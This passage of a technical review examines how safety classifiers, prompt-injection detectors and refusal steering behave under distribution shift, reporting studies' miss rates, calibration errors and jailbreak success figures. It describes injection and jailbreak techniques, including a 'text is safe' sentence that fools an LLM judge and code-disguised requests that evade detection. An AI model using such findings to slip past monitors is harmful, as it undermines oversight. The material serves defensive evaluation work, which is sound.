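Pampari and Ermon tested importance weighting on image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained on two classes of images in a ratio of 1 to 4 and tested at 4 to 1, so they knew the exact weights. Ordinary Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.134 to 0.163. The weighted version lowered it to 0.040, close to the 0.037 achieved using labels from the new data. This shift was easy because only the class proportions had changed.

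Results with estimated weights were mixed. Across 20 transfers between real image collections, weighted Platt scaling had lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling in 18, but it was worse than no calibration in 7. ECE fell from 20.6% to 7.7% on the transfer from one set of handwritten digits to another, but rose from 2.1% to 8.1% on a transfer from product photographs to everyday ones. Adding noise to correct weights could also make the method worse than no calibration.

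Zou and colleagues' repair, the Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble, needs no weights for individual inputs. It fits one calibrator on the ordinary calibration set and another on a deliberately hard subset with ten wrong predictions for every right one. For a new batch of unlabelled images, it mixes the two calibrators' outputs $z_{\text{easy}}$ and $z_{\text{hard}}$:

$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new batch}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration set}}.$$

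The hard calibrator gets more weight if the classifier is much less confident than usual. On black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects, $\alpha$ was 0.64 for a ResNet-152. Its ECE on these sketches was 24.6% uncorrected, 15.8% with temperature scaling and 10.4% with the mixture. A more flexible, spline-based calibrator improved from 19.6% to 6.9%.

On ordinary ImageNet images, the mixture barely worsened calibration because $\alpha$ was 0.99. Under mild corruption it raised the spline calibrator's ECE from 1.8% to 3.7%, but at the highest corruption level it lowered ECE from 11.1% to 4.0%. An older method, which always fits the calibrator on artificially perturbed images, did more harm at low corruption. Combined with temperature scaling, it had an ECE of 4.4% at the highest level but 9.3% at the lowest, where the uncorrected classifier had 6.1%.

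The mixture depends on the classifier being less confident on hard inputs, and Zou and colleagues say it may therefore fail under adversarial attack. In a refusal system it could also fail without any attack on the confidence itself, because a few disguised requests among thousands of ordinary prompts would barely change the batch average. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets each temperature by the rank of a prediction's confidence rather than its raw value. This is steadier when a shift inflates all scores together, provided they stay in roughly the same order.

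Calibrators designed for shift don't reliably beat simple ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners or new locations for wildlife cameras. Without an ensemble, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the calibration set, and this helped with every calibrator they used. But better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data, so an operator would have to decide which matters more.

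Recalibrating on a few labeled examples from the new data remains the most dependable fix. *Baszta* (2026) reports this for a Polish safety classifier with several harm categories. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on the original data gave an average F1 of about 0.22 on a new dataset. Temperatures and thresholds fitted on 172 examples from that dataset gave 0.699 on the other 348.

### From these classifiers to refusals

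A calibrator carries over the error pattern of the data it was fitted to, whether the scores are for photographs, answers or harmful prompts. An operator can best check it with a small labelled sample of new prompts, including harmful ones.

The ECE figures don't measure how often refusal decisions are wrong. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE sixfold without changing any predicted labels, and a score that can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones can also have a low ECE.

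Most of these shifts, such as cloud cover, were not chosen to defeat a classifier, whereas an attacker keeps only the rewordings that get through. ImageNet-A comes closest to that kind of selection, because its creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. On those images, Zou and colleagues' ResNet-152 had an ECE of 50.9%, which temperature scaling lowered to 42.6% and their mixture lowered to 38.1%. ImageNet-A is still comparable to a static attack set, because the photographs did not change after the recalibration.

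## Tests of safety classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

A correction fitted to a safety classifier on one collection of prompts often helps little on another, as is also true of image classifiers and language-model judges. The test sets for safety classifiers also differ widely in their share of harmful prompts, and some contain no harmless ones. Averaging results over such sets can make a correction look better than it is.

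### Carrying a temperature to new datasets

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published an early broad test of nine guard models on 12 datasets. Six of the models can classify prompts: three versions of Meta's Llama-Guard, two of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers fitted each model's temperature on XSTest and applied it unchanged to the other datasets. For contextual calibration, they used a single space as the content-free input.

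The table gives each model's average ECE on prompts, in percent. The first three columns of figures cover all seven prompt datasets. The fourth leaves out XSTest, because a temperature should do well on the data used to set it. The last leaves out HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Effect of temperature without XSTest | Effect of contextual calibration on mixed datasets |
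|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.8 → 29.1 | 19.7 → 17.8 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 → 24.0 | 20.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 16.5 → 16.9 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 22.6 → 23.5 | 19.7 → 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 22.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 → 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 16.0 → 15.6 | 18.1 → 33.7 |

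Temperature scaling lowered Llama-Guard's average ECE by only about two points, mostly because its ECE on XSTest itself dropped from 20.5% to 9.4%. On the other six datasets, the borrowed temperature helped three models by at most 0.7 points and hurt three by up to 1.0.

Contextual calibration helped only two of the six models on the five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. It appears to help five models when the two datasets with only harmful prompts are included, because for most models it pushes every score towards "unsafe", which cannot cause a false alarm on those two. The problem is clearest with WildGuard, which gives the correction's blank input, a single space, a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. The correction therefore raises a score of 0.01 to about 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset,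 where most prompts are harmless. Batch calibration raised the average ECE across all seven datasets for all six models.

A temperature fitted on prompts from the same dataset as the test prompts reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than one fitted on XSTest. Liu and colleagues fitted it on 100 labelled prompts from the training set of WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and applied it to the separate test set. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the XSTest temperature. Llama-Guard 3's ECE fell from 20.5% to 16.4%, compared with 20.4% for the XSTest temperature. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, did about as well, lowering the two models' ECE to 20.9% and 15.0%. But on OpenAI's moderation dataset, it raised Llama-Guard 3's ECE from 13.9% to 28.3%.

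At a threshold of 0.5, Llama-Guard missed 60.9% of WildGuardMix's harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones. Temperature scaling changes neither figure. Error rates also varied greatly between datasets. Llama-Guard 3 missed 2.1% of HarmBench's direct requests but 50.0% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts that users typed into a public chatbot.

Liu and colleagues then tested WildGuard on prompts from a HarmBench collection that includes jailbreaks, where it had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Most of this calibration error probably came from correct flags with too little confidence, rather than from confidently missed attacks. If every prompt in the collection is harmful, as its construction suggests, an F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard flagged about 87% of them, so missed attacks could account for at most 13 points of the ECE.

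The average ECE of the six models on these prompts was 50.8%. The XSTest temperature lowered it to 49.1% and contextual calibration to 43.9%, though shifting predictions towards "unsafe" carries little risk on this collection too.

Guard models that screen replies face another kind of shift, because language models word their replies differently. Llama-Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr, although these subsets contained only 62 and 33 replies.

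### From curated prompts to real users

An operator who refuses every prompt above a fixed score cares more about the threshold than about ECE. *Beyond AUROC* tested whether thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real ones, using five detectors on four chat models. It set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded the 5% target.

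Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, the average share of attacks that MTK caught fell from 97% to 57%. Its earlier detection rate had depended on a threshold so low that it also flagged almost a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

The losses were uneven across the 12 families of attack. One family, SAA, appends an optimised string to a harmful request. With Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on this family but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the reset threshold. With Llama 2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share of SAA attacks it caught from 11.4% to 100%. At a stricter target of 1% false positives, no detector that reads a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the families.

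Changing the score itself can improve detection of one attack family but weaken detection of others. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

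Thresholds also transfer poorly for classifiers that judge an image together with text. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), two calibrated scores with a 5% target had average false-positive rates of 5.1% and 6.0% on the familiar benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports false-positive rates as high as 79% for the same target. Some transferred thresholds worked, but the operator could not have known in advance which ones would. Resetting the threshold using harmless examples from the new source met the study's criterion in every configuration.

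That repair needs only known harmless prompts. Reweighting old examples to resemble new ones is less dependable. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that the weights collapsed to a single minimum value for three of four classifiers, without any warning.

### Prompt-injection detectors at a frozen threshold

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that an application passes to a language model, such as an email that the model has to summarise. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge, asking it whether a text contained an injection and computing a score from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

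Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of standalone injections, then froze it. The thresholds for the three released detectors were only 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless inputs flagged.

| Test set (attacks, harmless inputs) | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Language-model judge |
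|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone injections, the source of the thresholds (263, 399) | 54.8%, 1.0% | 53.2%, 1.0% | 83.7%, 1.0% | 31.2%, 1.0% |
| Harmful instructions in documents (60, 778) | 65.0%, 39.7% | 21.7%, 14.5% | 90.0%, 2.7% | 46.7%, 0.1% |
| Hijacking instructions in documents (150, 778) | 69.3%, 39.7% | 69.3%, 14.5% | 96.7%, 2.7% | 80.5%, 0.1% |
| Jailbreaks (396, 398) | 13.6%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 16.6% | 8.3%, 19.6% | 8.1%, 8.8% |
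| Harmless prompts with words typical of injections (0, 339) | –, 46.0% | –, 19.2% | –, 13.0% | –, 2.9% |

The harmful instructions insert scams or misinformation. The hijacking ones change what the model does without adding harmful content, for example by making it answer in emoji or another language.

Miss rates for the released detectors ranged from 1% to 97%, and false alarm rates reached 46%. However, the thresholds were already poor before any distribution shift, since all three detectors missed more than half the attacks in the dataset used to set them. Jailbreaks were easier for every detector to catch than the source attacks. The measured distance between datasets did not predict how much detection worsened, because a classifier trained to distinguish the source attacks from each new set did so almost perfectly every time, even for the jailbreaks.

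A controlled experiment by Biswas helps explain why classifiers miss instructions in documents. Biswas placed harmlessly worded instructions in ordinary documents, and ProtectAI-v2's average score fell from 0.523 for the instruction alone to 0.070 inside a document. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction but 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding, so length did not cause the drop. Prompt-Guard-2 scored these instructions close to zero with or without a document.

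A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters followed 41% of the instructions in documents, and one with 3 billion followed 43%. The instructions that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the misses were real attacks.

### Calibration error on attacks alone

Expected calibration error (ECE) over all inputs barely reflects these misses. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on documents with harmful instructions, ECE was only 0.062 over all inputs, but Biswas reports a calibration error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so even a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have had an ECE of 0.072.

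This attack-only calibration error is a useful warning, but the name is misleading. Every attack has the label 1 and no score exceeds 1, so all the gaps point in the same direction. For $n$ attacks $x_i$, the error is simply

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{attack}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i).$$

A detector that gave all 838 inputs a score of 60/838 would be perfectly calibrated on the whole set but have an attack-only error of 0.93. Giving every input a score of 1 would reduce that error to zero, but the detector would then flag everything, so attack-only error should be reported with a false-positive rate.

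Calibration error doesn't account for the decision threshold. Prompt-Guard-2 gave the attacks an average score of 0.093, an error of 0.907, but still caught 78% of them because its threshold was 0.004. The danger is in reading a score of 0.093 as a 9% chance that the prompt is an attack.

Biswas also measured how low the missed attacks scored. One minus the score averaged between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. Much of this result follows from the low thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges, because anything that Prompt-Guard-2 misses at a threshold of 0.004 must have a value above 0.996. Even so, an operator who sent only borderline scores, say between 0.3 and 0.7, to a human reviewer would catch none of these misses.

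### A misplaced threshold or a failed score

On hijacking instructions, the judge and ProtectAI-v2 both missed most attacks, but for different reasons. The judge missed 80.5%, although its AUROC was 0.909. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents instead of the intended 1%, so its threshold was too high for this kind of text. ProtectAI-v2's AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance, and it flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents but only 30.7% of the attacks.

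Biswas reset ProtectAI-v2's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless documents, but the detector then missed 99.3% of the hijacking attacks. After the same reset, the two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96% and 100%.

The judge's AUROC of 0.909 only partly supports Biswas's description of its failure as purely a matter of the threshold, and Biswas reports no reset threshold for the judge. The judge could have this AUROC even if it caught no further attacks until it flagged about 11% of harmless documents, since 0.805 × 0.113 is 0.091, the gap between 0.909 and a perfect score. This is a practical concern because the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUROC of 0.894 on harmful instructions in documents, nearly as high as the judge's, but missed 68.3% of those attacks when its threshold flagged only 1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would probably help the judge, but the AUROC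 doesn't show how many attacks it would catch at an acceptable false-positive rate.

Because the judge follows instructions, it also has a weakness that the other detectors lack. When Biswas added a sentence telling the classifier that the text was safe, the judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9% on a mixed set of about 210 attacks. The same sentence made ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 flag more attacks, apparently because it resembled an injection. In a separate test, automatic rewriting made detectors miss more attacks, but many of the rewritten attacks no longer worked.

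These figures come from small samples. The document tests used 60 and 150 attacks, all built from one collection, BIPIA, and each threshold depended on about four of the 399 harmless source prompts. Detecting an injection is also a different task from deciding whether to refuse a request. For example, an instruction to answer in emoji is an injection if it arrives inside an email but a legitimate request if the user types it. The miss rates on hijacking are therefore poor estimates of how often a refusal filter would miss harmful requests. Detecting jailbreaks is closer to the refusal task, and the results there were much better, although Prompt-Guard-2's false-positive rate was 17 to 20 times its target.

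### Holding out whole datasets

A classifier can also look better than it is if its developer tests it on prompts from the same sources as the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* measured this effect for linear activation probes, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. It compared the usual test, in which each dataset supplies both training and test prompts, with a stricter one, in which the probe is trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

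Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising the source of a prompt is often enough to classify it. A separate classifier identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts. The usual test overstated performance by 12.5 points even on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts.

The fall in AUROC reflects both misplaced thresholds and poor ranking. The stricter test pools scores from 17 probes, each trained with one dataset left out (the smallest dataset was merged with another). If one probe's scores are consistently lower than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly's instructions and 17.4% on business emails from the Enron corpus. A separate threshold for emails would correct this difference if the operator can tell which inputs are emails.

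How well the probe ranked prompts within a dataset also varied, with an AUROC of 0.994 on one collection of prompt attacks and 0.655 on BIPIA. No threshold would make the probe much better on BIPIA. This agrees with Biswas's results but does not independently confirm them, because both studies used the same collection.

Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the activation directions that identified a dataset lowered accuracy, probably because some of them also helped identify attacks.

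The choice of language model also mattered. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B. A developer who had validated the method on Llama would have had no reason to expect it to fail on Qwen.

The most relevant comparison for refusal decisions is between the probe and Llama-Guard 3 when both flag 3% of harmless prompts. Llama-Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, while the held-out probe caught 63.9%. The probe did better on instructions hidden in documents, catching 60.4% compared with 27.4% for Llama-Guard 3. An operator would learn little about performance on either kind of attack from a single average over both.

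Rewording a judge's instructions can move its operating point as much as changing its threshold. Across four wordings, Llama 3.1 8B caught from 11% to 93% of hidden instructions, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. All of these tests used static attack sets.

### A guard trained to predict risk

The best recent results come from training a new score rather than rescaling an old one. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) left the protected model unchanged and built a guard model that reads the start of a reply and estimates how likely the full reply is to be unsafe. To train the guard, they sampled 16 continuations of each partial reply and had a judge model label the results. The training target was the fraction labelled unsafe, so four out of 16 gave 0.25. The guard also receives the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so it has information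 about likely words that the protected model did not produce.

Huang and colleagues compared the guard with 13 alternatives on replies from three language models to prompts from three datasets. After ten tokens, the guard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset and the lowest ECE in eight. On Qwen3 8B's replies to one dataset, its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best alternative.

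That comparison favours the new guard. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same three sources as the training prompts, and the same judge model supplied the targets for both. Most of the alternatives were built to classify the given text rather than to predict the share of possible continuations that this judge would call unsafe. The ECE results therefore show that the new guard is well calibrated on familiar kinds of prompt, but not that it stays calibrated under distribution shift.

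The jailbreak test involved a larger shift, because Huang and colleagues chose the threshold on validation prompts from one of the training sources, then applied it to 100 harmful requests from each of two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They used six published jailbreak methods against Qwen3 8B. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded on average 53.8% of the time on AdvBench and 37.8% on HarmBench. With the guard, these averages fell to 0.83% and 0.67%, and no method succeeded more than once in 100 attempts on either collection. Llama-Guard 3, given the same ten tokens, reduced the averages to 3.67% and 1.17%, so an existing guard already achieved most of the reduction.

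Huang and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate on harmless prompts at this threshold, so the attack results cannot show whether the guard would be usable in an ordinary chat service. The attacks were also not adapted to the guard. Several methods search for wording that works on a language model, but Huang and colleagues describe no attack that used the guard's scores or decisions to search for replies it would miss.

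## Experiments that steer a model to refuse less

Steering a language model to refuse less can make it much easier to jailbreak, even when it answers more harmless prompts and still refuses plainly stated harmful requests. Testing only with such requests will miss this weakness. The best evidence comes from experiments on open models released in 2023 and 2024, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

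### Five methods on four models

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compares five steering methods. Four add a vector to the model's activations and differ in how they find it. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations on undesired examples from the average on desired ones. The linear probe method uses the weights of a classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of example. A supervised steering vector is trained directly to make the desired replies more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines that training with a probe. The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, comes from Wang and colleagues and removes a false-refusal vector after taking out its component along the true refusal vector.

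Goyal and Daumé fitted each method on 256 examples, with another 100 for validation. The desired examples paired helpful replies with ordinary instructions and with prompts from PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The undesired examples paired PHTest prompts with refusals. In the main experiment, they also added harmful requests paired with refusals to the desired examples, to train the vectors to preserve refusal. Partial orthogonalisation has such a safeguard built in. They chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with PHTest prompts and compliance with harmful requests. They used no jailbreaks for fitting or tuning.

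The jailbreak test put each of 25 known jailbreaks before each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 prompts. Llama Guard 2, a guard model, scored how harmful the replies were, and the safety score is one minus the harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer. The table gives each unsteered model's result, followed by the smallest and largest change across the five methods.

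| Model | PHTest prompts answered | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.43 (−0.21 to +0.57) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.52 (−0.02 to +0.38) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.64 (+0.02 to +0.31) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
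| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.35 (+0.15 to +0.20) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

Over-refusal fell on familiar prompts in all 20 combinations of model and method, and on the unfamiliar OR-Bench prompts in 18 of them. In one case, partial orthogonalisation made Llama 3.1 8B answer every prompt in OR-Bench's hard subset, which seems excessive because some of those prompts are probably mislabelled and deserve a refusal.

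On plain harmful requests, 16 of the 20 safety scores moved by 0.05 or less. All 20 fell under jailbreaks, with Llama 3.1 8B dropping from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. In 19 of the 20 combinations, scores on general-knowledge and mathematics tests changed little, so ordinary regression tests would also have missed the drop in safety. The exception was the supervised vector on Qwen, which lowered the general-knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33 and the mathematics score from 0.19 to 0.02.

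Adding harmful examples to the training data to preserve refusal barely helped difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1. Their average loss of safety under jailbreaks across the four models was 0.174 without the examples and 0.172 with them. The supervised vector lost less safety when trained with the examples, but Llama 3.1 8B steered with that version answered 21 percentage points fewer OR-Bench prompts than the unsteered model. With the version trained without them, it answered 32 points more.

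Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods with the largest gains in usefulness often lost the most safety. This roughly holds for Llama 3.1 8B, where the linear probe had the largest gain on PHTest and the largest loss of safety under jailbreaks. It doesn't hold across models, since Llama 3.2 3B gained the most on PHTest and lost only 0.08 to 0.15.

They found a similar weakness in a task unrelated to refusal, when they steered models to rely on a supplied passage over memorised knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B then followed the passage more often and still answered correctly when there was no passage, but when the passage was irrelevant, its accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. The jailbreak result may therefore be one case of a general problem, in which steering works on inputs like those used to fit it and fails on others.

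The jailbreak test uses a static set of 25 prefixes that existed before the experiment and that nobody revised to suit the steered models, so the result shows how sensitive the corrections are to a shift in prompts. It also depends on only those 25 jailbreaks, however many requests they precede. An adaptive attacker could try all of them and then others, so the success rate of the fixed set is at best a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve. The reported average is a loose bound because the attacker needs only one prefix to work.

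### Why a push towards answering also moves jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that jailbroken requests are close to harmless ones in the model's activation space, so a push towards answering moves both. If refusal depends on a linear boundary, adding a vector changes every prompt's refusal score by the same amount. Suppose the model refuses at scores of 0 and above. A plain harmful request scores 5, the same request with a jailbreak scores 1, and a harmless question about killing a Python process scores 0.5. A push of −2 brings these to 3, −1 and −1.5. The model now answers the harmless question, but it also answers the jailbroken request. It still refuses the plain harmful request, which started well above 0, so an engineer who validates only on plain requests would miss that the jailbreak now works.

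On this account, the vector mostly just moves the threshold, and the published figures for the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B fit that fairly well. Before steering, the model refused 57% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set and gave safe replies to about 55% of the jailbroken requests. After steering, both figures were 25%. If safe replies are counted as refusals, the separation $d'$ between the two groups was about zero before and after. The model's refusals already failed to distinguish these jailbreaks from these harmless prompts before steering, so steering did not cause that failure.

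PHTest prompts are easier to tell from jailbreaks. The same calculation gives a $d'$ of 1.12 before steering and 0.88 after it, while the refusal threshold, $c$, rises from 0.43 to 1.11. Steering reduced the separation somewhat, but it changed the threshold more. An operator could undo most of the damage by steering less, but most of the over-refusal would return.

This arithmetic doesn't cover partial orthogonalisation, which removes a different amount from each prompt and so could in principle remove little or nothing from jailbreaks. It had the smallest loss on Gemma 2 2B, at 0.10, but still lost 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B.

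### What a two-dimensional plot can establish

The evidence for the overlap comes from plots of the activations at each prompt's last token. Goyal and Daumé reduced these activations from thousands of dimensions to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. In the plot for Qwen2.5 7B, harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix were much closer to the harmless prompts than plain harmful requests were. Plots for the other models looked similar.

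Flattening data this way can bring points closer together but never push them apart, so groups that are clearly separate in the plot are also separate in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be easy to separate along a direction the plot leaves out. The plot is therefore good evidence that jailbreak prefixes move harmful requests away from where they normally sit, but weak evidence that nothing distinguishes the moved requests from harmless prompts. It also doesn't show that the overlap causes the loss of safety. A more direct test would check whether the requests closest to the harmless group were the ones that steering flipped from refusal to answer, but Goyal and Daumé don't report one.

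The choice of token also matters when comparing activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer them. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. A successful jailbreak would therefore look harmless in a plot of activations at the end of the whole prompt simply because the model is about to answer it.

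The model may therefore still represent a prompt as harmful even when it doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2. It recognised 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

How much of that signal remains depends on the class of jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Persona attacks, which assign the model a role, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Attacks that reword the request did the reverse. Requests disguised as code suppressed both signals and fell among the benign prompts. Goyal and Daumé took their prefixes from a research collection best known for persona attacks, so harmfulness was probably still detectable in many of the prompts that got through. If so, a better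 score could catch those prompts, but changing the threshold on the old score could not.

Chua and colleagues then retrained the model so that the two signals rise together. This goes beyond post-hoc correction but is a useful check on the account. The success rate fell from 47% to 6% for rewording attacks but only from 35% to 29% for code attacks, presumably because there was little signal to build on. They describe their attacks as static and did not test an attacker who knew about the retraining.

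### Steering for goals unrelated to harm

A developer can weaken a model's refusals using only harmless data. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from such data and added them to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The compliance vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a willing opening to a reply and a refusing one. The other came from 400 instructions, with and without a request to reply in JSON.

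The compliance vector reduced refusals of ordinary prompts from 18% to 1% in Gemma, from 9% to 6% in Llama 2 and from 2% to 0% in Llama 3. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The vectors also increased harmful answers to 400 plain requests from HarmBench. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, which is too large an increase to justify two fewer refusals per hundred ordinary prompts. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate from zero to 11.5%.

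Differences in design probably explain the contrast between Xiong and colleagues' results and those of Goyal and Daumé, in whose experiment plain requests mostly stayed safe. Goyal and Daumé steered at one layer and one token position and chose a strength that kept harmful compliance low. Xiong and colleagues applied the compliance vector at nine layers. They chose its strength to get good replies to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful questions from the SorryBench benchmark. This favoured settings that weakened the behaviour they went on to test. The JSON vector is cleaner evidence of an accidental side effect, because a formula set its strength.

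The size of that side effect is uncertain. On harmful SorryBench questions, the JSON vector lowered Gemma's refusal rate by 15 points according to one judge model and by 5 according to another. The two judges' estimates differed far more for unsteered Llama 3, with refusal rates of 25% and 86%.

Xiong and colleagues attacked the steered model with three automated methods that revise each prompt based on the model's replies, without access to the vector or the activations. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests for which each method obtained a harmful answer.

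| Attack and model | Requests | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over combinations of persuasive strategies, Llama 2 7B | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| Iterative rewording, Llama 2 7B | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Rewording with a branching search, Llama 2 7B | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The test used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's gains in the last two rows amount to just two and three extra successes. The first row is stronger evidence, and Llama 3 showed the same pattern under that attack, where the compliance vector raised the success rate from 73% to 93%.

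The Llama 3 figures also show why a static test can't bound the extra harm from steering. The compliance vector added about 36 points on plain requests but only 20 under attack, because the attack already succeeded against most requests without it. An adaptive attacker would succeed at least as often as a fixed set of prompts, but the share of that success due to steering could be larger or smaller than in the static test.

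To explain the effect, Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities on harmful replies. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens, which normally determine whether a model refuses or answers. This is consistent with the effect of both vectors, since a reply that opens with a JSON bracket does not start with the usual apology.

Xiong and colleagues' second piece of evidence is another plot, which is less reliable because it uses t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together but distorts the distances between groups. In a late layer of Llama 3, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed a line into the harmless region under the compliance vector, and 58.2% did so under the JSON vector. On SorryBench, however, the compliance vector lowered Llama 3's refusals by 14 or 56 points, depending on the judge, while the JSON vector lowered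 them by 2 or 3. Crossing the line is evidently a poor predictor of whether the model will answer, and Xiong and colleagues call the boundary only illustrative.

As a partial fix, they also tried a compliance vector built from 50 harmless instructions with willing replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. With this vector, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 5% of plain requests, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering in that experiment. Under the persuasion attack, the rate was 76%, close to the unsteered 73%. The new vector may be safer mainly because it has so little effect, as it lowered refusals of ordinary prompts only from 2% to 1%.

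### Removing the part that overlaps with refusal

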